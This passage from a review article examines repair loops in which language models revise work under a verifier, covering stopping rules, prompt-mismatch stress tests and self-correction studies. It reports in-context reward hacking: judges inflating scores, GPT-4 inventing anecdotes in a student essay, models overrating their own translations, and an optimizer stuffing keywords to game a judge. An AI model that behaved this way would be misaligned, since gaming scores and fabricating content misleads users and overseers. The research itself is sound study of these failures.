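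Wu and colleagues call this rule VRR-Stop, for "verify-repair-repeat". It compares stopping now with making only one more repair. The verifier's error rates affect b but not the threshold. In each round the verifier votes eight times on the current answer. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by (1 − r1)/r0, as with fresh attempts, and each rejection multiplies them by r1/(1 − r0).

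The rule needs estimates of all four rates. Wu and colleagues estimate α and β from at most 300 pairs of answers, taken before and after a repair and labeled for correctness. They estimate r0 and r1 from vote counts, without labels. For example, if right answers usually get seven votes out of eight and wrong answers usually get three, the vote counts form two clusters, and fitting the clusters gives both rates.

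These estimates can be poor without doing harm, because the decision depends only on whether G is positive. With Mistral-7B as the verifier, the estimate of r0 was 66 percentage points too low, but final accuracy was within half a point of what the same rule achieved with the true rates.

### Can approval rise while quality falls?

The model also shows when the acceptance rate can keep rising after true quality has peaked, the pattern that Wu and colleagues warn of. The verifier accepts a share 1 − r1 of the right answers and a share r0 of the wrong ones, so the overall acceptance rate is

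A = r0 + J·Q

where J = 1 − r0 − r1 is the verifier's discrimination. If the error rates are constant and J is positive, A and Q always move in the same direction. The paper names low discrimination as one possible cause of a split, but a low J only makes the acceptance rate respond weakly to quality. For the two to part ways, the error rates have to change (or J has to be negative, so that the verifier prefers wrong answers).

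Suppose r1 stays at 0.1 while r0 rises from 0.1 to 0.4 over several rounds, and the share of right answers falls from 80% to 70%. The acceptance rate then rises from 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. Someone watching only the verdicts would see a slight improvement.

In this model, drift towards the verifier appears as a rising r0. Each objection identifies a fault for the generator to remove, so the wrong answers that remain increasingly have faults that the verifier misses. In the invoice example, the tests might pass one in ten broken functions written from scratch but four in ten of those that an agent has patched test by test.

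Acceptance can also rise for a harmless reason. If the generator learns to lay out its right answers more clearly, r1 falls and more of them pass. The acceptance rate alone is not enough to distinguish this from drift.

### Experiments with corrupted prompts

Wu and colleagues tested their rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), short Python programs (MBPP) and tool calls (BFCL). The generators were open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In most settings the same model also acted as the verifier, and the loop allowed up to five repairs.

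Most of the GSM8K tests include a deliberate fault called prompt mismatch. The researchers change a number or a condition in the copy of the problem that the generator reads when it revises, while the verifier and the answer key still use the original. A generator that solves the altered problem correctly will therefore give a wrong answer to the original one.

In one problem traced in full, the first answer was $75, based on 15 billing intervals of 10 minutes each. It was right but received only four of the eight votes. The altered copy of the problem gave the interval as 17 minutes, and the generator used it to calculate a new answer of $40. The verifier, which still had the original problem, gave this answer six votes, and the loop returned it.

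The results for seven settings show how much depends on whether repair is safe:

| Setting | J | No repair | Five forced rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, prompts intact | 0.39 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, mismatch | 0.46 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B, mismatch | 0.23 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B, mismatch | 0.18 | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
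| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, mismatch | 0.03 | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.22 or 0.77 | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| BFCL single calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

(The paper gives two different values of J for MATH-500. VRR-Guard is a second rule, described below.)

The paper's headline result comes from the second row, where VRR-Stop beat five forced rounds by 60.6 percentage points. But five forced rounds is a very weak baseline when the prompts are corrupt. Compared with no repair, VRR-Stop gained 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.8, so it may have gained nothing. The comparison with Self-Refine and Reflexion, which ended at 0.080 and 0.095, has the same weakness, because both ran for a fixed number of rounds when they normally allow the loop to end earlier.

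A simple majority vote, which returns an answer once more than half of the eight votes accept it, scored 0.690 in this setting, and the stopping rule with the true rates scored 0.694. The scores are close because, under the model, both rules make the same decisions in the first round. An answer with five votes has a 75% chance of being right, and an answer with four has a 27% chance. The fixed point is 29%, so the stopping rule returns the first and repairs the second, as a majority vote would. VRR-Stop did slightly better with its estimated rates than with the true ones. Its estimate of r0 was 19 points too low, which probably made it give acceptances more weight and repair less often, and the error happened to help in this setting.

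### Where constant rates fail

In the first round of the second setting, the rates were α = 0.320 and β = 0.786. If they had stayed constant, the share of right answers would have settled near 29%, but it fell to 11.6%. With intact prompts, the first-round rates (α = 0.423 and β = 0.020) would have given about 94% after five rounds, but the actual share was 87.5%. The repair success rate there fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because the generator fixed the easy errors first. Both forecasts were too optimistic, which matters because VRR-Stop relies on first-round rates.

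In another experiment, the researchers limited the first drafts to 256 tokens, so many broke off early and only 45% were right. Two rounds of repair completed the drafts and raised the share to 87%. From the third round on, the researchers corrupted the prompts, and by the sixth the share had fallen to 12%. VRR-Stop ended at 69.3%, and the same rule with the true first-round rates ended at 72.0%. Neither rule could predict that repair was about to become harmful. Accuracy did not collapse under independent resampling with the same budget.

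These runs give only partial evidence that approval and quality diverge. In the 500-problem mismatch setting, repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one on 55% of the problems, and 24% of those damaging repairs then won a majority of the votes. Eight independent votes at the first-round false-acceptance rate of 36% would produce a majority only about 12% of the time. The higher observed rate could mean that false acceptances had become more common, or just that votes on the same answer are correlated. The paper illustrates the divergence with a diagram and individual cases but gives no measured acceptance rate for each round.

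A collapse this large would also be hard to hide. The acceptance rate could have stayed at its initial 69% while the share of right answers fell to 11.6% only if the false-acceptance rate had risen from 36% to 67%. A much smaller rise would hide a gradual loss of five or ten points.

### Strong verifiers, uninformative verifiers and a fallback

A better verifier did not make the repairs safer. On GSM8K, the researchers paired Qwen2.5-3B with a process reward model (a model trained to grade the steps of a solution) that had a J of 0.805. Five forced rounds still cut the share of right answers from 72.7% to 9.7%, because a fixed schedule revises every answer whatever the verdict. Even with the true rates, the stopping rule reached only 66.3%, below the 72.7% without any repair. Accurate verdicts limited the damage, but the rule still sent some right answers to a repair step that usually broke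 them.

VRR-Stop failed with Llama-3-8B as the verifier. This verifier accepted 39% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones, so the vote counts formed one cluster instead of the two the method relies on. From 300 answers, the method estimated a false-rejection rate of 7.7%, when the true rate was 60.9%. Its estimate from 120 answers had been 27%, so more data made the estimate worse. Because the estimated rate was so low, the method treated each rejection as strong evidence of an error, and the loop kept repairing correct answers. Final accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 80.3% for the first answers.

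For such cases Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, which does not estimate any rates. It keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only when a new one gets at least five more of the verifier's eight votes. An answer with four or more votes is never replaced, because a later one would need at least nine. With the Llama verifier, this rule reached 79.3%. A version that kept the answer with the most votes, without the margin, scored 45 points lower. When a verifier votes almost at random, small leads are common and large ones are rare, so the margin mostly keeps the first answer.

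That caution lowers the score when repair works. With intact prompts, VRR-Guard reached 81.0%, VRR-Stop 84.5% and five forced rounds 87.5%. Forcing five rounds was the best policy in this setting but the worst in the others, so judging a fixed number of rounds requires knowing α and β.

Stress tests like these can show how a loop fails once repairs become harmful, and whether a rule limits the damage. The researchers produced the high β themselves by corrupting the prompts, so the tests cannot show how often repairs are harmful in ordinary use. Similar faults may arise naturally, for instance when a long conversation is shortened and a requirement drops out. The paper labels only four of the six collapsing settings as prompt mismatch. The other two, MATH-500 and single tool calls, had damage rates of about 0.62, which would be more worrying if their prompts were intact. In another setting,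 tool use over several turns, repairs hardly changed anything and quality stayed flat.

### Code repair with a reliable stop

Repairs can also do harm when the prompts are intact. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) studied models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on HumanEval's 164 problems. One model writes a program, the loop runs it against the tests, and a model then revises it using the error message. With early stopping, the loop returns a program as soon as it passes. Without early stopping, every program is revised three times.

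| Generator and reviser | Right at first | Right after three rounds, early stopping | Net change in each forced round | Initially right programs broken by forced revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, then Llama 3.2-3B | 69 | 99 | −6, −7, −22 | 62% |
| Llama 3.2-3B for both | 76 | 93 | −7, −9, −13 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for both | 132 | 136 | −7, −10, 0 | 14% |

The repair model explains the contrast that McAndrews calls a paradox. Forced revision changes quality by (1 − Q)α − Qβ. If the loop stops on a perfect verdict, only the first term remains, and the number of solved problems cannot fall. Forced revision does more harm when the first draft is better, because there are more right answers to break. The coding model broke only 14% of its right programs, but that was 19 programs, while early stopping gained it just four.

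The verdict was always correct because the loop used the benchmark's own tests, which also determined the final score. The cumulative figures therefore show the most that early stopping could achieve, and a project whose tests miss some bugs would do worse. The figures in the table also come from single runs. For the main HumanEval pipelines in this study, single runs scored about five to eight problems higher than five-run averages. Revision still helped over five runs, with Llama 3.2-3B solving an average of 76.6 problems without it and 94.0 with it.

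The study also suggests why α falls over successive rounds. On HumanEval, revision fixed 50% to 67% of the programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only 4% to 24% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. An error message such as "variable not defined on line 12" identifies the fault, while "expected 5, got 3" describes only its effect. After a round or two, most of the remaining errors are wrong results.

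### The dispute over self-correction

Running code provides evidence from outside the model. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how well language models correct their reasoning without such evidence. That year, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models could not do so reliably. According to *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Huang and colleagues also traced some reported gains to stopping rules that consulted the correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* Wu and colleagues cite both groups for the finding that models without reliable external signals may overlook their own errors and change right answers to wrong ones.

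*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* describes a model that draws boxes around described objects and revises each box twice. An earlier version of the study counted the best of the three boxes for each image and reported a gain of 2.4 percentage points over a single attempt. That gain depends on the answer key, because choosing the best box requires knowing the correct one. No rule that a user could apply beat keeping the first box.

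One such rule was to ask the model whether each box was correct and stop once its confidence reached a threshold. In one trained version of the model, the first box was right 79.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 69.3% with a 50% threshold and to 66.7% with a 90% threshold. The higher threshold did worse because it forced more revisions. Most of the model's boxes were right, but its average confidence was only about 40%. The correlation between its confidence and a box's accuracy was about 0.22.

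A verifier's accuracy can be misleading when the first answer is usually the best. For a second version of the model, trained further with reinforcement learning, choosing the box with the highest confidence picked the best of the three for 84.6% of the images. Always choosing the first box would have done so for about 90%.

More accurate verdicts might not have fixed this loop. When the researchers drew the correct box on the image as a hint before a revision, the average overlap with the true box rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. A generator that hardly uses its feedback has a low α, however accurate the feedback is. The researchers tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, so other models may respond better to a drawn box.

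In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on M3ToolEval, a benchmark where the model writes a program that calls several tools, for example to plan a trip. One of the comparison methods was Self-Refine, which used free-text criticism and did not run the code.

| Model | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Revision after running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
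| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Free-text criticism lowered the success rate of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the reasoning model o3-mini, and raised that of the other two by 21 points each. Those two had the weakest first attempts, which fits a model of repair in which revision helps when there is more to fix. But Gemma's final success rate was well above GPT-4.1's, so the task alone does not determine the success rate at which a loop settles. Revision based on the program's output or error improved all seven models.

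These results support a narrower claim than the title of the 2023 paper. Some recent models improve their work without outside evidence, but not reliably, and a capable model can lose accuracy by trying. None of these studies tests the strongest reasoning models of 2026 or measures α and β for a large model. A model that already checks its work before answering would probably leave fewer errors that another check could fix, but it is unknown whether it would also change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

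### Ranking answers and deciding when to stop

Giving the criticism more structure helped considerably. In LeVine and colleagues' method, the model first uses the task and the tool documentation to write a list of checks, or rubric, and then grades each program against it from 1 to 10. The loop stops at a score of 10, after two rounds without improvement, or after five rounds, and then the highest-scoring program is run. Average success across the seven models was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for a single attempt.

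The gain came largely from fixing errors that do not crash the program. In one example, the program passed "-pool" as a hotel preference to try to exclude hotels with a pool. The call would have run without an error and returned the wrong hotels. The rubric flagged the argument, and the next version searched without it and then removed hotels with a pool from the results.

The same scores gave different results depending on how they were used. When the system drew five separate programs and took the one with the highest score, rubrics raised the success of the four OpenAI models by 10 to 14 points but did not help Gemma or Qwen. When the scores controlled a repair loop, Gemma reached 0.85 and Qwen 0.84. Ranking requires scores in roughly the right order across the whole scale, while stopping requires only that the top score be reliable. Gemma's middle scores predicted success poorly, but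 87% of the programs it scored 10 were right.

A summary such as J can therefore undervalue a verifier for one job and overvalue it for another. Stopping depends on r0 and r1 at the chosen threshold, and these rates also depend on what the loop submits. Gemma's scores separated right from wrong programs better on revised drafts than on independent ones, so a test on independent drafts would have underestimated its usefulness in the loop. Still, 13% of top-scoring programs were wrong, and nothing in the loop would trigger another check of them.

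The same study tried a simple program that checks whether each tool call matches its documented signature. Used as feedback in a repair loop, the checker raised the OpenAI models' success rate to between 0.70 and 0.73. When it was used to choose among five drafts, the rate was 0.54 to 0.57, which is worse than taking a single draft. A correctly formed call can still contain the wrong value, so the draft that best matched the signatures was often not the right one. The errors the checker reported were nevertheless useful for fixing badly formed calls.

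The rubric method failed when the documentation was wrong. LeVine and colleagues replaced every documented parameter name with a generic one such as "arg0". GPT-4o's success rate fell from 0.71 to 0.60 with a single attempt and from 0.83 to 0.42 with the repair loop. The rubric listed the false names as requirements, so the loop rewrote correct calls to satisfy them. Shortening the documentation also lowered both success rates, but the loop still did better than a single attempt.

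This resembles prompt mismatch, but in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the verifier still had the correct problem and could, at least in principle, reject the damaged answer. Here the generator and the verifier relied on the same false document. A verifier that shares the generator's source of error will approve the resulting damage, so each harmful edit raised the score.

### A guarantee that rests on β = 0

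Some theoretical results imply that repair loops will succeed. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) model a language model working with a formal verifier, a tool that checks mathematically whether a program meets a specification. The process has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the conditions needed for a proof, and running the solver that checks the proof. Each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ, and a failed attempt leaves the process at the same stage.

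Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so four stages take 4/δ. With δ = 0.25, the average is 16 attempts and the chance of needing more than 30 is about 4%, which helps in setting a limit on attempts. For any δ above zero, the loop reaches the verified state with probability 1 if it may run indefinitely.

The guarantee follows from assuming that δ is constant and greater than zero, that earlier failures do not affect later attempts, that no attempt undoes a completed stage, and that the loop never leaves the verified state. In the terms of the repair model, β is zero, so the fixed point α/(α + β) is 1 for any positive α. Dantas and colleagues support the bound with more than 90,000 simulated trials of the same four-stage process. These trials confirm the arithmetic but cannot show whether language models behave this way.

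McAndrews's results suggest where the assumptions fail. Revisions often broke working programs, so progress was not permanent without a reliable way to stop. On 7 of the 164 HumanEval problems, no configuration succeeded. In two of those, the models used the same undefined name in every run, although the error message identified it. For such a problem, δ is effectively zero, and a larger budget would only repeat the same mistake.

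Even when the loop reaches the verified state, the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification for the invoice function requires only that the output be in date order, a function that returns an empty list satisfies it.

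## Experiments in refining open-ended text

An essay has no answer key and cannot be tested the way code can, so the verifier in a writing loop is usually a language model. The most direct way to check whether its scores are accurate is to have people rate the same texts, but few experiments have done this at scale.

### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays from students' college applications. A language model acting as judge scored each essay and suggested changes, then the same model acting as author rewrote it. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. The researchers ran the process separately with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in four settings that differed in how many earlier rounds each role could see, which gave 92 sequences of essays per model.

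The judge and the author used the same rubric, which scored Conventions (grammar and punctuation), Depth (development of ideas), Details (vividness) and Style (the writer's voice) from 1 to 10, plus an overall score. The prompts required the judge to suggest improvements even if the essay was good, and the author to make real edits instead of copying the text. The loop forced revision because it could not end before the fifth round.

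As a held-out check, the researchers hired 23 annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site. All were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. Three annotators rated each essay with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. A second judge, using the same model and rubric, also rated every version. It saw one essay at a time, without earlier versions or feedback, and its scores did not affect the loop.

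GPT-3.5's in-loop judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The in-loop judge then scored the edited essays much higher than the humans did, and its scores stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. The scores from the judge without history stayed close to the human scores. Pan and colleagues call the gap between the in-loop and human scores in-context reward hacking, because it develops within the model's context, without any change to its weights.

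Agreement with human ratings on the original essays was therefore a poor guide to how the judge would score later versions. A user who set a threshold by comparing GPT-3.5's scores with human ratings before starting the loop would have accepted essays that people rated well below that threshold.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its in-loop judge also scored the edited essays higher than the humans did, but the human scores rose in later versions too. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

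### Better grammar and invented anecdotes

For GPT-3.5, the human scores kept rising with the judge's only on Conventions. On Depth, Details and Style, the human scores leveled off after one round or fell in the last few. The judge was thus useful for verifying grammar but poor at verifying the rest of the rubric. Grammar has rules that most readers agree on, and a model can fix a comma without knowing anything about the student. An overall score combines both kinds of item, so better punctuation can mask a loss of depth.

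In one published sequence, GPT-3.5 revised a student's essay about leading a choral speaking team, which ended with a joke about reaching the top three. After the judge asked for deeper reflection, GPT-3.5 added general sentences about trust and motivation, and the Depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, it returned a virtually identical essay, but the judge lowered the Details score from 9 to 7, so a two-point difference can evidently be noise. The fourth revision removed the joke and added more general sentences.

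The GPT-4 sequence has a more serious problem. The original essay gave general advice about happiness and contained no personal stories, so the judge asked for some. The author wrote about a lonely semester at college and a helpful quotation from Seneca, then added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. After the third revision, the judge gave the essay 10 on every item. (The transcripts include a fifth item, Originality, that is missing from the paper's rubric.)

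A student who submitted this essay would be submitting invented experiences. The annotators could not have noticed the inventions, because each saw only one version. Their ratings measure how well an essay reads, so the held-out check is also a proxy. Some of the rise in GPT-4's human scores may come from additions like these.

### Shared blind spots or shared context

Pan and colleagues think that the judge and the author rely on the same shortcuts because they are the same model, so the edits move the essay towards text that both roles wrongly favor. The judge without history was also the same model and should have had the same blind spots, but its scores stayed near the human ones. A shared model is therefore not enough to explain the inflated scores, which must also depend on what was in the in-loop judge's context.

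The results from the four settings suggest that context contributes to the divergence between the judge's scores and human scores. The divergence was clear when the judge and the author both received one earlier round, and larger when both received three. It was not statistically significant when one received one round and the other received three. The amount of context can't fully explain this, because the mismatched pairs received more in total than the pairs with one round each. Pan and colleagues suggest that a growing shared dialogue influences the models more than the short instructions that distinguish their roles, so that both misinterpret the rubric in the same way.

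A simpler explanation is that the judge raises its score when it sees that the author has followed its advice. This would account for the difference between the two judges, but it also predicts inflated scores in the mismatched settings, where the judge still saw at least one earlier round. Neither explanation fits all the results. The evidence is also thin. Each setting had only 23 essays, and a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not prove that the settings differ.

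Telling a model about earlier rounds can also lower the scores it gives. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score, which was drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models rated the same texts lower on average with this information than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points, and the share that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

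In the one case where Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge to ignore the extra information, the shift in scores did not shrink. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reduce it either. The shift was smallest for code reviews. The prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number.

When a loop revises only rejected texts, every revision follows a failing score. If the judge can see that score, it may pull the new score down and lead the judge to reject a text that is now good enough, and another revision may damage the text. This pull towards earlier scores doesn't explain the essay results, however. Scores in the published essay sequences mostly rose, and the pull would have slowed that rise.

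### When the harm is to something else

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), also uses the term "in-context reward hacking", but for a different problem. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, a model in the experiment repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The evaluation used simulated humans.

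In the tweet experiment, the loop may have achieved its stated goal, since a more toxic tweet can attract more replies, but that goal did not account for toxicity. In the essay experiment, the judge and the humans used the same rubric, but the judge's scores were wrong by that standard. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, counts both omitted requirements and incorrect assessments as proxy error, but they need different remedies.

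Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make the invoice function faster, and the agent does so by removing log entries that the accountant needs. A test for the log entries would help, but a more accurate timer would not. By contrast, if a GPT-3.5 judge overrates Depth, the remedy is a better way of assessing Depth, because adding more items to the rubric would leave that error in place.

The two problems also affect stopping differently. Ending the tweet loop earlier reduces both toxicity and engagement, so someone has to decide how much toxicity is acceptable. Once human ratings of an essay have peaked, further rounds lower them with no benefit in return. A held-out check that measures only engagement would miss the toxicity in the tweets.

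### Models that overrate their own revisions

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied loops in which a model keeps a revision only if it scores the revision higher than the previous version. They measured self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own output and the output's true quality. Six models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, into English and revised the translations over ten rounds. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts one point and each major error subtracts five, down to a minimum of −25.

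For most of the translations, the researchers estimated quality with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from the start and the end of the loop for three of the models:

| Model | Human score at start | Human score after ten rounds | Model's own score at start | Model's own score after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
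| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

After ten rounds, all three models rated their own translations almost perfect, but the human scores had hardly changed. One source sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first version described rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. Two revisions later, the sentence still contradicted itself and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 had raised its score for the translation from −11 to 0.

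The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. The models also tended to overrate text in their own style. When Xu and colleagues had them paraphrase another system's translations, quality fell, but the models treated the paraphrases as improvements.

A large self-bias is harmless in some uses. Wahi points out that a proxy score equal to true quality plus a constant still ranks outputs correctly, so the highest-scoring output is also the best. GPT-3.5 started with a bias of almost 20 points. If that bias had been the same for every translation, the loop could still have kept the better versions, although a fixed threshold would have had to be raised by the same amount. The stronger evidence of failure is that the models' scores rose while the human scores did not.

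The rule for keeping revisions accounts for part of that rise. Suppose every version of a translation is equally good, and the model's scores vary randomly around the same average. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of eleven versions will still end with a score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without revision, when models generated several translations and chose the one they scored highest. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.75 points with one translation, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32.

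This also limits what the essay experiment shows about judges without history. In the translation loop, the model had access to at most the previous round, and its scores still became inflated. In the essay experiment, the scores of the judge without history had no effect on the loop. If the loop had used them to choose which versions to keep, it would have selected for that judge's errors as well. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

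Refinement worked better on a task with a simpler goal. The models had to write a text containing about 30 given words, and the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained all of them rose from about 2% to 20% in five rounds. The model's own estimate rose much faster, and actual progress then stalled. On translation, model size made some difference. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 leveled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the 7- and 13-billion versions kept growing. Translation quality improved consistently when the feedback came from a program that had access to the reference translation, an early example of a verifier with evidence from outside the conversation.

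### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated the essay experiment or the self-bias study on models from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) still cites Xu and colleagues' paper as its evidence for self-bias. The exact size of either effect in current models is therefore unknown, although newer work covers parts of the question.

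The closest parallel is *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), which used 984 papers submitted to a peer-review system for language technology conferences. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. The reviewer saw only the current version. The editor's instructions varied by setting: they limited it to cosmetic changes, neither encouraged nor forbade deeper changes, or encouraged any change that would get the paper accepted, including making up results. In some scenarios, the loop raised the overall score of 36% of the papers.

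Those scores were a weak proxy for quality from the start. Averaged over five prompts, Qwen's scores for the original papers differed from the average human score by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving every paper 2.5 would have been slightly more accurate, with a difference of 0.68. Human reviewers of the same paper also agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.26, so a few human reviews would not reliably measure quality either.

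*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports the most favorable result, for a system that revises research papers over five rounds. The system's own automated reviewer gave 30 original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each an average of 6.53. A second automated reviewer outside the loop found the same upward trend, and the paper concludes that the gains are genuine. The second reviewer makes it less likely that the system merely exploited the quirks of the first, but both reviewers could share a preference that human experts would reject. If the best revision is the one the first reviewer scored highest, selection also inflates the 6.53 average somewhat.

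*MaRGen* (2025) describes a system that writes market research reports and revises them until its reviewer gives a perfect 10 for clarity and layout, which took at most four rounds. Its developers suspected that the reviewer raised its scores only because it expected revisions to be better, so they had a model compare two versions without indicating which was newer. The model consistently chose the later one, which makes expectation an unlikely explanation. A brief human inspection also favored the later reports. But a report that has a 10 can't score any higher, so the score can't show whether another round would help.

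Newer studies still find that models favor their own writing. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models scored their own feedback to students higher than human experts did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers had accepted all the model-written papers after two rounds of revision but had still not accepted 5% of the human-written papers after five. Some of those papers may have been weaker, so the second result is less clear evidence of bias.

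Models also exploit faulty feedback in tasks other than writing prose. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and early o1 models gamed the rules of a task after repeated reflection in context, without further training. *COBALT* (2026) finds in-context reward hacking when recent models revise programs in response to incorrect tests.

A loop can also revise a prompt that a system will use again. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer whose judge heavily weighted certain keywords. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those keywords. In what appears to be the same case, Wahi reports that the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Such a change affects every later answer rather than just one text, but a person can compare the new prompt with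 the old one and undo the change.

### Stopping when the text settles

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a writing loop without a judge. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 a paper's title and abstract and had it revise the abstract, then revise its own revision, for ten rounds. They used 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and 15 from ICML 2020.

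They call the process textual relaxation, because the changes shrink quickly and the text settles into a form that the model mostly leaves alone. To measure each change, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next and divide by the length of the longer version. With the model's default settings, the average change in revision t, counting the first as t = 0, closely followed

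d(t) ≈ 0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The formula gives a change of about 6.6% in the first revision, 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third. Because of the last term, changes of about 0.7% continue indefinitely.

Under the resulting stopping rule, a text counts as settled when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and change the word count by less than 3%. All the abstracts met this condition. For the 2025 abstracts, the settled stretch began on average after about 2.4 revisions with default settings, and after 1.4 at a sampling temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness. The rule needs no judge or labeled examples, and it saves the compute that would go to rounds that change almost nothing.

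The prompt probably contributed to this result because it instructed GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences unchanged and avoid unnecessary rewording. The prompts in the essay experiment required new suggestions and real edits every time, and GPT-4 kept rewriting. In three consecutive versions, its essay on happiness opened with the "grand tapestry of life", the "intricate dance of life" and the "grand waltz of life". A rule that stops the loop when changes become small might never have ended this one, even though the judge had already given the essay full marks.

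When a text does stop changing, the model no longer finds anything to revise. This is self-verification, so it can lead to false acceptance of a text that still contains errors. GPT-4 found no errors in its contradictory sentence about the rats, so it would have had no reason to revise it again.

The size of a change is also a poor measure of its importance. Changing "increases" to "decreases" in a 1,500-character abstract replaces two letters, about 0.1% of the text. That is far below the 2% limit, but it reverses a finding. Because most of the editing happens in the first few rounds, an early revision can also remove an important qualification before the rule has any effect, and the rule would then return the settled version without it.

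To check quality, Wu, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten of the abstracts. It rated the tenth revision best every time and found that all versions preserved the technical meaning. The average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 out of 5 to 4.1 after one revision and to 5.0 after ten. More than half of that gain came after the first revision, when the edits were already getting smaller. The later edits may have been unusually good, or Gemini and GPT-5.5 may favor the same style of scientific prose.

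No human rated the abstracts, and the researchers acknowledge that expert reviewers would provide stronger evidence. The study shows that this model, with this prompt, soon stops making substantial changes to a short, already polished text. It does not establish whether the settled version is the best one, or whether longer or more creative writing would settle in the same way.

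## Experiments that change what the verifier can see

In the essay experiment, the judge's scores drifted away from human ratings when its context included earlier rounds. A judge without those rounds in its context can also fail, because what it reads may not include the fact that determines whether the work succeeded.

A transcript-only verifier sees only what the generator has put in the conversation. If the invoice agent reports that all twelve tests pass, the verifier can look for matching test output there, but it can't run the tests. An external-evidence verifier inspects the result or its effects independently of the generator's account, for example by running the tests on the saved file. The goal command in some coding tools uses a transcript-only verifier.

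In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested how much the verifier's access matters by running the same agent on the same task with three different verifiers.

### A signup page with three gates

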